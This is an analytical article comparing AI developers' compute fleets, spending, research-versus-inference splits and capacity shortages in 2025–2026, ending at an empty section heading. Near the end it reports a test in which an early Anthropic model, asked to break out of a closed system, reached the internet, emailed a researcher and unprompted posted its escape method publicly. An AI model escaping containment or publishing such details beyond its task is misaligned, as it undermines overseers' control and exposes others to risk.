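Alphabet's cost item for shared AI research gives a rough check. By late 2025 it had reached an annual rate of $17 billion to $22 billion. If half of that paid for compute at just under $1 per H100e-hour, DeepMind would have had more than 1 million H100e for research alone. Epoch AI thinks that estimate may be too high.

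Meta owned about 1.84 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 0.46 million H100e of AMD chips, and about 1.72 million H100e of these were running. Epoch AI assigns 52 percent of the running capacity to Meta Superintelligence Labs and adds about 91,000 H100e that Meta rented, for a total of 1.00 million, with an interval of 0.61 to 1.64 million. Here, too, the lab's share of its parent's chips is the weakest input to the estimate.

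### Which parts of the ranking are safe?

These are the estimates that Epoch AI published on September 9, 2026, for the end of 2025. The last two columns are calculated from them.

| Developer | Central estimate (million H100e) | 90% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom | Gap to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.7 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 | 9% |
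| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2.0 | 32% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.7 | 43% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 1.3 | 65% |

OpenAI's interval overlaps with both Anthropic's and DeepMind's, but its lead over DeepMind is less certain. To exceed OpenAI's central compute estimate, Anthropic would have needed about 2.0 gigawatts at its average efficiency. That is 44 percent more than OpenAI's memo attributes to it, and Anthropic's compute bill was less than half of OpenAI's. DeepMind would have passed OpenAI if it had 51 percent of Google's running chips instead of 46, and nobody outside Google can estimate that share to within five percentage points.

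If the estimates are independent, a rough calculation from their intervals gives about a 90% chance that OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic and about a 60% chance that it had more than DeepMind. The 90% figure is probably too low, because the OpenAI and Anthropic estimates are likely to share errors. OpenAI's memo gave the power of both fleets, so if one power figure includes cooling, the other probably does too. In that case, both fleets would be smaller than estimated, but their ranking would be the same.

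The same calculation gives DeepMind about a four in five chance of having been ahead of Anthropic, and Anthropic about a two in three chance of having been ahead of Meta's lab. Meta's lab would have overtaken Anthropic with 64 percent of Meta's running chips, well inside the range that Epoch AI considers plausible. It would have needed 96 percent to match OpenAI, leaving almost nothing for Meta's recommender systems. SpaceXAI was probably fifth, as Epoch AI says, since Meta's lab would have been behind it only if the lab's compute was near the bottom of its range.

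The size of a gap is much less certain than its direction. The central estimate of Anthropic's gap to OpenAI is 32 percent, but the intervals allow Anthropic's fleet to have been anywhere from a little over 40 percent the size of OpenAI's to slightly larger than it. Calling the gap "about a third" is fair, but the evidence isn't precise enough to distinguish a 32 percent gap from a 40 percent one.

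The inputs also come from sources of very different quality.

| Developer | Company disclosures | Press reports and outside estimates | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 | Cloud bills of $6.8 billion and $16.3 billion | Whether the power includes cooling; the mix of Nvidia chips |
| Anthropic | None for its total capacity | 1.4 GW, from OpenAI's memo; cloud bill of $6.8 billion; size of Amazon's campuses | Trainium2's share of the fleet |
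| SpaceXAI | Chips and power at Colossus | Satellite-based dates for each stage | Rented chips; whether the next stage had opened |
| Google DeepMind | About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business | Google's chip holdings | DeepMind's share of each half |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Most 2025 capital spending goes to the core business | Meta's chip holdings | The lab's share; how much rented capacity was running |

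### Why was Anthropic's bill so much smaller than its fleet?

At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 74 percent as much power as OpenAI and 68 percent as many H100 equivalents, but it had spent only 42 percent as much on compute during the year. Epoch AI lists late growth, cheaper chips, power efficiency and accounting as possible reasons for the difference. It did not estimate how much each contributed, but Anthropic has since published accounts that make a rough estimate possible.

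Using Anthropic's own figure for its 2025 spending, $7.33 billion according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), raises that spending only from 42 to 45 percent of OpenAI's.

The accounts also show when Anthropic spent the money. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) puts compute spending at 251 percent of sales in the first quarter of 2025, when sales were $376 million, and at 48 percent in the second quarter of 2026, when they were $11.6 billion. An outsider can estimate the spending in every quarter by combining these percentages with the totals Anthropic reported for longer periods.

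| Quarter | Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense |
|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.9 billion |
| April–June 2025 | $1.4 billion |
| July–September 2025 | $2.0 billion |
| October–December 2025 | $3.0 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $3.4 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $5.6 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $9.9 billion |

Anthropic spent more than two thirds of its 2025 total in the second half of the year. By the end of December it was spending at a rate of about $12.6 billion a year, roughly half of the $24 billion a year that OpenAI would have reached with steady growth. Late spending therefore explains part of the mismatch, but not most of it. It may explain even less, because OpenAI's spending may also have accelerated late in the year. OpenAI's fleet grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, while its annual spending grew only 2.4-fold.

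| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW | 74% |
| H100e, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 68% |
| Spending in 2025, press reports | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion | 42% |
| Spending in 2025, with Anthropic's own figure | $16.3 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| Yearly rate of spending, end of 2025 | about $24 billion | about $12.6 billion | about 52% |

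A difference in price could explain the remaining distance between 52 and 68 percent. Dividing each company's rate of spending by its estimated fleet gives about $1.60 per H100e-hour for OpenAI and $1.21 for Anthropic, which is 24 percent less. Trainium2 supplied a bit under half of Anthropic's H100e. If Anthropic paid $1.60 per H100e-hour for everything else, it would have had to pay about 74 cents for Trainium2, less than half as much.

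That discount is large but believable, since a dollar spent on Trainium2 chips in late 2025 bought about 2.4 times as much performance as a dollar spent on GB200s. Anthropic also rented Google's TPUs, and if those were cheap too, the discount on Trainium2 could have been smaller.

Power efficiency helps explain the step from 74 to 68 percent, but it can't explain why Anthropic's spending was so much lower than you would expect from its H100e.

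The one accounting difference that outsiders know about makes the puzzle slightly harder. Anthropic's bill, unlike OpenAI's, includes third-party inference. Without third-party inference, Anthropic's 2025 bill would have been about 40 percent of OpenAI's.

Another possibility is that OpenAI's memo overstated Anthropic's capacity. If Anthropic paid the same $1.60 as OpenAI, its spending at the end of the year would have covered about 900,000 H100e, or roughly 1.0 gigawatt, which is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Subtracting the 500,000 to 700,000 H100e at Amazon's two campuses would leave 200,000 to 400,000 for all of Anthropic's Nvidia and Google chips and any other Trainium. That is possible, but cheaper chips are the more likely explanation, because OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its rival's capacity.

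### What changed in 2026

Epoch AI has no fleet estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind or Meta's lab after December 2025, so a comparison for late 2026 has to start from spending. Anthropic's spending of $9.9 billion in the third quarter is an annual rate of almost $40 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. If Anthropic's spending quadruples and OpenAI's triples, Anthropic's would rise from 45 percent of OpenAI's in 2025 to 60 percent in 2026.

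OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic had spent about $18.8 billion by the end of September. If it spends only as much in the fourth quarter as it did in the third, it will finish the year at $28.7 billion, or 57 percent of OpenAI's plan.

OpenAI may not have kept to Brockman's $50 billion plan, which dates from before July. In February it told investors that its long-run compute bill would be around $600 billion, but a July presentation put the bill at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). However, OpenAI raised less than half of the $30 billion it had first sought from investors in the autumn (CzechCrunch, 2026, *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká*), and that could hold spending down.

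The same article, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, gives figures that set an upper limit on OpenAI's compute bill. In the third quarter OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion before stock compensation, so its operating costs excluding stock compensation were $20.9 billion. If its compute spending is growing steadily toward $50 billion for the year, compute made up about $14 billion of those costs, and Anthropic's compute bill was about 70 percent of OpenAI's. Even if OpenAI had spent all $20.9 billion on compute, Anthropic's bill would have been 47 percent of OpenAI's, slightly more than in 2025. The gap in spending has therefore almost certainly narrowed.

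It is much harder to tell whether the gap in chips has narrowed, because Anthropic's average price rose. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), but demand in the third quarter exceeded what it had booked, so it bought the $5 billion of short-term compute. As an indication of what such compute costs, Google leases about 280,000 H100e from SpaceX for $920 million a month, or $4.50 per H100e-hour. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh puts this at roughly twice the spot price, the going rate for renting the same chips without a contract, and says the spot price had itself risen 40 percent since February.

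At Google's rate, $5 billion a quarter rents only about 500,000 H100e. The other $4.9 billion would rent 1.4 million at the $1.60 per H100e-hour that OpenAI seems to have paid in late 2025, or 1.85 million at Anthropic's $1.21. Anthropic would then have averaged about 1.9 to 2.4 million H100e over the quarter. That is up to twice its December fleet, on three times the spending.

If OpenAI spent $14 billion in the quarter at $1.60 to $2.00 per H100e-hour, it had 3.1 to 3.9 million H100e. Anthropic's gap in chips would then be between 25 and 51 percent, a range that includes the 32 percent gap of December 2025. The prices are assumptions, and newer or cheaper chips could raise either total. Still, Anthropic spent 70 percent as much as OpenAI, and using that figure as its share of OpenAI's compute would probably overstate the share. The same method understated it in 2025.

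Third-party inference has probably also become a larger part of Anthropic's total compute. Almost half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud businesses of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. If the cost of serving customers splits the same way, those sales accounted for about 13 percent of Anthropic's compute bill, up from about 10 percent of its compute in 2025.

Forecasts made in the spring have not held up well. Tech Brew reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic expected to spend a combined total of nearly $65 billion in 2026. Counting OpenAI's $50 billion, the total would reach almost $79 billion even if Anthropic's spending stayed flat in the fourth quarter. Forecasts of capacity may have been too high. In May, Epoch AI cited third parties who expected each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which would leave little or no gap in power. Even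 at the efficiency of Anthropic's 2025 fleet, 5 gigawatts would mean 4.3 million H100e, about twice what its third-quarter bill suggests. SpaceX is due to deliver more chips to Anthropic by December, but not enough to make up the difference. Anthropic could come closer to 5 gigawatts if it is paying much less for its long-term capacity than it did in 2025.

SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at its two Colossus sites in mid-2026. Anthropic's lease left SpaceXAI with at most 1.1 million of that until Google's lease began in October. That was still well above the 0.62 million SpaceXAI had the previous December. No comparable figures exist for the labs at Google and Meta. Google expected just over half of its machine-learning compute to go to its cloud business in 2026, nearly the same as in 2025, but that doesn't show how much of either share DeepMind received.

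## Does the gap look different for research and for inference?

At the end of 2025 Anthropic had about a third less compute than OpenAI, but it seems to have put a larger share of its compute into research. The research gap was therefore probably smaller than the total gap, and the inference gap was probably larger.

An outsider can estimate research and inference compute by dividing each developer's fleet in the same proportions as its compute spending that year. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e and spent about half its compute budget on research, which gives 0.87 million H100e for each use. Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e and spent $4.1 billion of a reported $6.8 billion, or 60 percent, on research.

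| Use | OpenAI (million H100e) | Anthropic (million H100e) | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.74 | 1.19 | 68% | 32% |
| Research | 0.87 | 0.72 | 82% | 18% |
| Inference | 0.87 | 0.47 | 54% | 46% |

The claims that Anthropic's compute was most of OpenAI's and that it was barely half of OpenAI's could both be true if the first is about research and the second is about inference.

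The research figure in the fourth column follows from

research ratio = total ratio × (Anthropic's research share ÷ OpenAI's research share)

which here is 0.68 × 60/50, or 0.82. If OpenAI's memo overstated Anthropic's power, all three ratios are too high by the same proportion, but research is still where Anthropic was closest. That order depends only on which developer gave more of its compute to research. Outsiders can therefore be more confident about the order of the gaps than about the size of any of them.

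### How much the split matters

The next table keeps OpenAI at half and half and varies Anthropic's research share.

| Anthropic's research share | Research compute, as a share of OpenAI's | Inference compute, as a share of OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 68% |
| 55% | 75% | 62% |
| 60% | 82% | 54% |
| 65% | 89% | 48% |
| 70% | 96% | 41% |

Anthropic would have matched OpenAI's research compute if it had used 73 percent of its own compute for research. OpenAI's research share is uncertain too. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's research compute at about 900,000 H100e in one passage of its documentation and at close to 1 million in another. If the figure is 1 million, Anthropic had 72 percent as much compute as OpenAI for research and 64 percent as much for inference, so the two gaps are similar.

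Anthropic's later disclosures fit a research share near 60 percent of compute spending. The company puts its 2025 compute spending at $7.3 billion, about half a billion more than the press reported. If all of the extra went to research, the research share was 63 percent, and if none did, it was 56 percent. According to Downing, serving customers took at most 44 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2025 and 27 percent a year later. A straight line between those figures puts customers' share at about 31 percent at the end of 2025. Free users would have added up to 7 points, leaving a little over 60 percent for research and Anthropic's own staff.

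A weaker point is the assumption that a developer's chips split between research and inference in the same proportions as its spending. That holds if every H100e costs the same, but Anthropic probably paid about 74 cents an hour for an H100e of Trainium2 and $1.60 for an H100e of its other chips. If it had used all its Trainium2 for research, 60 percent of the spending would have bought 70 percent of the H100e. If it had used all of it for inference, the same research spending would have bought only 46 percent, and Anthropic would have been further behind in research than in inference. Neither extreme is likely, because Anthropic trains and serves Claude on all its main types of chip, but a range of 50 to 70 percent still describes the evidence more fairly than a single figure of 60.

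Comparing spending doesn't require that assumption. Anthropic spent about half as much as OpenAI on research in 2025 and about a third as much on inference. Both gaps are much wider in dollars than in H100e, but the inference gap is still the larger of the two.

Unlike Anthropic, Google DeepMind may have had more research compute than OpenAI, even though its total was 9 percent lower. Epoch AI tentatively infers from Alphabet's spending that DeepMind used about 1 million H100e for research. If so, it had about 15 percent more compute than OpenAI for research and a third less for inference. The evidence is too thin to be sure, but it is a good reason not to assume that the developer with the larger fleet also had more compute for research.

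The compute gap between Anthropic and OpenAI may have become more uneven between research and inference in 2026. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, a Swedish business report from November, cites the Financial Times as saying that only about a quarter of Anthropic's compute serves paying customers. Applying that share to Anthropic's third-quarter bill of $9.9 billion, and adding 7 percent for free users, gives about $3.2 billion for inference for those two groups and $6.7 billion for research and staff use. If OpenAI spent $14 billion and still divided it in half, the two companies spent nearly the same on research, while Anthropic spent less than half as much on inference. OpenAI's split is a guess for this period. The comparison also overstates how close Anthropic was in research chips, because it was paying high prices for short-term compute.

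Inference compute also serves developers' own staff, which complicates the figures. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month this autumn. If OpenAI's inference fleet is larger than Anthropic's, some of the extra compute may be serving OpenAI's own researchers.

### How freely compute moves

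Whether the three gaps deserve separate attention depends on how easily a developer can switch compute between research and inference. For most of Anthropic's fleet, switching looks fairly easy. The company runs its chips as a single pool, and Forlini describes a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which jobs run on which of its Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. Anthropic says this took years of significant investment to build, so a developer with several kinds of chip and no such software would find switching harder. Anthropic cited its experience in both training and serving models on Google's TPUs as one reason for agreeing in October 2025 to use up to a million of them, according to CNA's *Anthropic to use Google's AI chips worth tens of billions*.

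OpenAI has moved compute from research to inference in an emergency. In March 2025, a new image generator that could imitate the style of Studio Ghibli films brought ChatGPT a million new users in a single hour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company was "forced to do a lot of unnatural things", as UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* recounts. It borrowed capacity from its research division and slowed the release of new features.

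Some chips move between research and inference every day as customer demand rises and falls. Axios' *AI's compute wars* cites an unnamed source who said that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. Suppose Anthropic's average of 0.47 million H100e for inference came from using 0.60 million during twelve busy hours and 0.34 million during the other twelve. Research would then have had 0.59 million in the busy hours and 0.85 million in the rest. If OpenAI kept a constant 0.87 million on inference, the inference gap would have been 31 percent in the busy hours, when customers are most likely to hit a limit, and 61 percent in the rest. If OpenAI shifted its chips in the same proportion, the gap would have been 46 percent around the clock. The gap between the two companies' yearly averages would be the same in both cases.

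Only some research can wait until night. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step and exchange results constantly. If the developer takes away a tenth of them, the whole run stops until engineers restart it from a saved copy on the remaining chips. Small experiments, evaluations and synthetic data generation are much easier to pause. Most research may be easy to pause, since Denain and Wu found that final training runs make up only a small share of it. But some of the other research is also hard to pause, because trial runs and training runs for unreleased models can be as large as the final run.

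Some chips suit one use better than the other. A GB300 counts as 2.5 H100e but has about 25 times an H100's capacity for serving agents. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s and 40,000 GB300s, which are equal in H100e. If it serves agents on the H100s and does research on the GB300s, swapping the two groups multiplies its agentic capacity by ten, while the H100e split stays half and half. The factor of ten is a hardware maximum that real software won't reach, but two developers with the same H100e for inference can clearly differ a lot in how many agents they serve. A developer can therefore reduce an inference gap by swapping chips, without taking any H100e from research. After the swap, it would gain much less by moving the H100s to inference as well.

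Running a model takes only enough connected chips to hold it, which can be a single rack. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips on one fast network. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s and in late 2024 built a cluster of 100,000, which Epoch AI estimates was roughly 15 percent of Meta's AI compute at the time. A developer can also serve customers from a training cluster, but it can't do a final training run on small rented sites, however many chips they have in total. It can still use those sites for small experiments.

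This limit probably mattered little for Anthropic in 2025, since Amazon's Indiana campus alone had 470,000 H100e, although chips on one campus don't necessarily share one network. It could matter more for a developer that fills gaps with short-term rentals from many suppliers. Colossus 1, which Anthropic rented in 2026, is a single large site, though.

**Third-party inference.** Anthropic may be unable to move its third-party inference, about 0.12 million H100e, to research. Without it, Anthropic had about 0.35 million H100e for inference. That is 41 percent of OpenAI's figure, which probably already excludes third-party inference. If third-party inference is included for both developers, using the highest estimate for OpenAI, Anthropic had 36 percent as much inference compute as OpenAI. The inference gap is around 60 percent either way, and the research gap stays at 18 percent.

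These limits allow a rough estimate of how much of Anthropic's fleet could not be switched between research and inference. Third-party inference took 10 to 16 percent of the fleet. If final runs took the same share of research compute as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, they occupied another 6 to 14 percent. That leaves at least 70 percent, and perhaps more than 80, that Anthropic could have switched. Large trial runs would lower this figure, and the network limit might too, but the estimate would have to be badly wrong for the limits of the chips to have mostly determined Anthropic's split.

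### Choice or constraint?

The argument for looking only at the total is that developers can move chips between research and inference. However Anthropic divides its chips, its shortfalls in research and inference against OpenAI add up to 0.55 million H100e. It could have matched OpenAI's 0.87 million for inference and had 0.32 million left for research, or matched OpenAI in research and had 0.32 million left for its customers, but not both. On this view, the 46 percent inference gap is a result of Anthropic's priorities and could have been different a week later, while the total is outside Anthropic's control, at least until new capacity arrives.

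The opposing argument is that moving chips from serving to research is possible but expensive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost seven dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. The last dollar surely brought in less than this average, but a developer that moves serving chips to research while customers are waiting still gives up a lot of revenue.

Moving chips the other way delays research, and the delay depends on how long the move lasts. Suppose OpenAI shifted a tenth of its fleet from research to customers, which would cut research compute by a fifth. If the shift lasted four weeks, researchers would lose about six days' worth of their normal compute. If it were permanent, a ten-week project would take twelve and a half weeks, and so would the next one. According to OnlyCFO, models less than six months old bring in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's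 revenue, so research delays there would affect sales quickly. Sales would not fall by 80 percent if Anthropic released nothing for six months, because many customers would keep using the older models, but rivals would have that time to win them over.

Being able to move chips between inference and research also doesn't protect a developer from buying too much compute. Axios quotes Dario Amodei as saying there is "no hedge on earth" against that. If customer demand falls short, Anthropic can use the spare chips for research, but research doesn't bring in the revenue to pay the rent on them.

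For a surge in demand that lasts a few weeks, the gap in total compute is the better measure, because a developer can temporarily move research compute to inference with little loss. Over a year, the separate research and inference gaps matter more, because research compute largely determines how good the next model is, and inference compute determines how many people can use the current one. Most arguments about who is ahead concern months or years, so the separate gaps are usually worth estimating, despite their wider margins of error.

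Anthropic limited its customers' usage at peak times in the spring of 2026, during a half-year in which at least 66 percent of its compute spending went to research and internal use. The limits look more like a choice than a constraint, unless most of the research chips were unfit for serving customers. That is unlikely, because Anthropic describes its compute as a single shared pool.

The $5 billion Anthropic spent on short-term compute in the third quarter is harder to interpret. It may have paid the premium over long contracts because its researchers' chips couldn't serve more customers. It may equally have judged that keeping those chips in research was worth more than the premium, in which case it was short of compute overall and its split between research and inference was sensible.

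Idle chips would be the clearest test of whether compute moves between research and inference. If it can't move, a developer will sometimes have idle research chips while its customers hit their limits, or idle serving chips at night while its researchers wait. If it moves freely, neither situation should last long. Developers have this data hour by hour, but none of the five publishes it. A monthly split of compute would be a decent substitute, especially around the launch of a popular model. If the research share dropped in the launch month and recovered before any new capacity arrived, that would show that the chips move. If customers face limits for months and the research share doesn't change, outsiders would also need to know whether those research chips could have served them.

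## When is a developer short of inference compute?

Outsiders can't easily tell whether customer demand at current prices exceeds what a developer's inference chips can serve, because they see only the usage the developer allows. Demand also depends on model quality and usage limits.

Even the current price can be unclear. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so an extra request costs them nothing, and someone who runs coding agents all day could use almost any amount of compute. Every subscription therefore needs a limit, even at a developer with plenty of chips. The developer is short if subscribers who reach the limit have to wait even though they would pay for more. Windsurf, a coding tool, introduced daily and weekly quotas in March 2026 but sells extra use at per-token prices, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. If customers can buy as much extra use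 as they want, all demand at that price is met, and the quotas only set how much use the subscription includes.

Model quality affects compute shortages because customers can switch developers. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, a third of the second quarter's rate. thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to customers disliking several recent Claude models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, and adds that the data-retention rules for one Claude model and the summer season may have contributed. Hindustan Times reported in October that daily use of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, had risen tenfold since early August. A customer who moves from Claude to Codex reduces any shortage at Anthropic and adds to any shortage at OpenAI.

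### Average demand and peak demand

Suppose a developer has 100 units of inference capacity. Its customers want 60 units on average over the day but 120 at the peak. On average it has 40 units more than it needs, yet at the peak it is 20 units short. How serious the shortage is depends on how long the peak lasts. If it lasts four hours, demand in the other twenty hours must average 48 units for the daily average to be 60.

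| Period | Demand | Served | Turned away | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four peak hours | 120 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Other twenty hours | 48 | 48 | 0 | 52 |
| Average over the day | 60 | 56.7 | 3.3 | 43.3 |

Idle capacity averages slightly more than 40 units because customers turned away at the peak use no compute. The developer fails to serve 5.6 percent of demand even though, on average, more than 40 percent of its capacity is idle.

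Renting 20 more units would end the shortage, but the developer would need them only four hours a day, so each hour of use would cost six times the hourly rent. At Anthropic's return of almost seven dollars for each dollar spent on serving, extra chips for a four-hour peak would barely cover their cost, and chips for a two-hour peak would lose money, unless researchers could use them for the rest of the day. A well-run developer may therefore choose to be short of compute at its busiest hours.

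Moving customers to other hours is cheaper. If everyone turned away at the peak came back later, demand in the quiet hours would rise only from 48 to 52 units, and the developer could serve all of it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic tried this in March 2026, when it tightened its peak-time limits and temporarily doubled its off-peak allowance.

### Limits, outages and cancelled products

Limits that apply only at peak times are fairly good evidence of a shortage, because a developer with spare chips around the clock gains nothing by shifting customers to off-peak hours. Limits that apply at all hours are weaker evidence, because the developer may be losing money on its heaviest subscribers. In early April 2026 OpenAI began charging companies for Codex by the token instead of by the message, which makes long agent sessions cost more. That could have been a response to scarce chips, but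 a company with idle chips might do the same to stop losing money on a few heavy users.

Companies also have reasons to deny that a limit comes from a shortage. In 2025, customers of Amazon's Bedrock service, through which Amazon sells Claude, complained of arbitrary usage limits. People inside Amazon had described the capacity problems as a "disaster", according to The Decoder's *AWS reportedly faces customer frustration over Anthropic usage limits*. Amazon's spokesperson said that the limits had nothing to do with capacity and were meant to ensure "fair access" amid "unprecedented demand". But Amazon probably wouldn't have needed limits to ensure fair access if it had had enough chips for everyone.

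Generous usage limits are poor evidence that a developer has enough compute. Axios reports that when Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. OpenAI was closing Sora in the same weeks, partly to free up chips, so it was probably using scarce compute to win over Anthropic's customers.

Outages were the most visible sign of trouble at Anthropic. Claude's API was available 98.95 percent of the time over the 90 days to April 8, 2026, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by The Decoder. That is almost 23 hours of downtime. Established cloud companies typically aim for 99.99 percent, or about 13 minutes of downtime over the same period. David Hsu, founder of the software company Retool, said he preferred Anthropic's model but had moved to OpenAI because Claude kept going down.

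Too many requests can bring a service down. Software faults and botched updates can too, and both are more likely at a company whose revenue more than tripled in a few months. An overall uptime figure can't separate these causes. Downtime mostly during American working hours would suggest overload, since software faults can happen at any time, although engineers also tend to release updates during the day. The outages are at least consistent with the other evidence from that spring, when Anthropic was limiting peak use.

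Cancelled products are ambiguous evidence of a shortage, because companies often drop products that few people want. OpenAI closed Sora's website and app on April 26 and planned to close the version for software developers in September. It wanted the compute for coding and business products, which suggests that it could earn more by using the chips there. But a company with enough compute would also close a weak product if it could return the rented chips and stop paying for them. Better evidence comes from OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, who told the Journal that she spent much of her time looking for compute that would be available soon, and that OpenAI was shelving projects for lack of it.

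Closing a product also makes the remaining shortage look smaller. People who would have paid to make videos with Sora no longer count as unserved customers, because OpenAI no longer offers the product.

### Rental prices and short-term purchases

In April 2026 an hour on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $4.08 on the spot market, 48 percent more than two months earlier. CoreWeave had raised its prices by more than 20 percent and begun asking smaller customers for three-year contracts. By late October, rents had risen since January by 160 percent for the H200, 120 percent for the B200 (a Blackwell chip) and 35 percent for the older H100, according to figures in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

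Rents like these are evidence that compute was scarce across the industry, but they don't show which developer was short. They can also rise because new servers cost more to build. Memory chips were in short supply all year, and The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs* blames AI companies' long-term deals for much of the shortage. In a market that works well, a high price ends a shortage because anyone who pays it gets the chips. Rising rents therefore mainly measure how expensive it has become for a developer to fix a shortage.

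The prices are also uncertain. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The advertised price was 29 percent higher for the same chip in the same week, so a change of a few percent in either measure means little.

Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, which is stronger evidence of a shortage because a company with enough chips has little reason to pay a premium for more. Compute cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it buys short-term compute "during periods of high demand" and plans to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

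Much of this compute probably came from SpaceX. SpaceX's accounts include $5.03 billion in revenue from an unnamed customer in the same quarter, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the two amounts nearly match but does not say that they are the same money.

A developer may also rent for short periods for other reasons. If it doesn't know whether its growth will last, it may accept a higher price for the right to leave, and Anthropic puts off ordering chips until it is surer of its needs. It may also have trouble finding sellers. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from them. But demand beyond what Anthropic had booked explains why it needed so much compute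 so quickly, which these two reasons don't.

When Anthropic runs out of capacity, it can limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive compute, according to an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Anthropic limited usage in the spring and bought expensive compute in the summer. Limiting usage leaves some demand unserved, while buying compute reduces the shortage but adds to costs. Someone who looked only at usage limits could conclude that the shortage had gone away when Anthropic had paid several billion dollars to contain it.

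### Why did Anthropic restrict Mythos?

A developer may also delay a model or offer it to only a few customers because it lacks the compute to serve everyone. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 selected companies and organisations. It cited security, but OpenAI suggested the reason was a lack of compute.

Anthropic gave detailed security reasons for limiting the model's release. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* describes a test in which researchers put an early version in a closed system and asked it to break out. The model got onto the internet, emailed a researcher and, without being asked, posted details of its method on public websites. Anthropic also said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Semafor's *Anthropic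 says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026) adds that no fixes existed for the flaws. Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain critical software so that they could repair the flaws before anyone else had a model that could find them.

The evidence that Anthropic restricted the model because it was short of compute was circumstantial. Anthropic did so in the same weeks that it was capping usage and having outages, and a public launch of its most capable model would have brought in a lot of new traffic. Serving about 50 organisations took very little compute. Anthropic promised them $100 million in free use, which would have cost it perhaps $15 million in compute at its average margin for that half-year.

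The June release helps separate the two explanations. Anthropic launched two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners. Fable 5 has filters that pass requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to a weaker model, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards. The two should need about the same compute per token, so a shortage can't explain why Anthropic sold one to anyone who paid and kept the other for partners. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) attributes the restriction on Mythos to cybersecurity concerns.

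Compute did affect the terms on which Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public. Subscribers could use it at no extra charge until June 22, after which they had to buy credits. Anthropic promised to put it back into subscriptions when "sufficient capacity allows us to do so". Software developers could still buy it without waiting, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. So Anthropic had enough compute for everyone who would pay those prices but too little to include the model in a flat monthly fee.

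It is harder to be sure how much compute mattered in April. The public release came a month or so after Anthropic rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, as one would expect if compute had been the obstacle, but Anthropic also needed time to build and test the filters. If compute had been the only problem, Anthropic could have sold Mythos to everyone at a very high price, much as it later sold Fable 5 at a high price. Instead, it chose customers based on what they did, so security was more likely the main reason. The shortage may still have made it easier to hold Mythos back, because Anthropic couldn't have served it widely and so gave up less revenue.

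### Unmet demand and high margins

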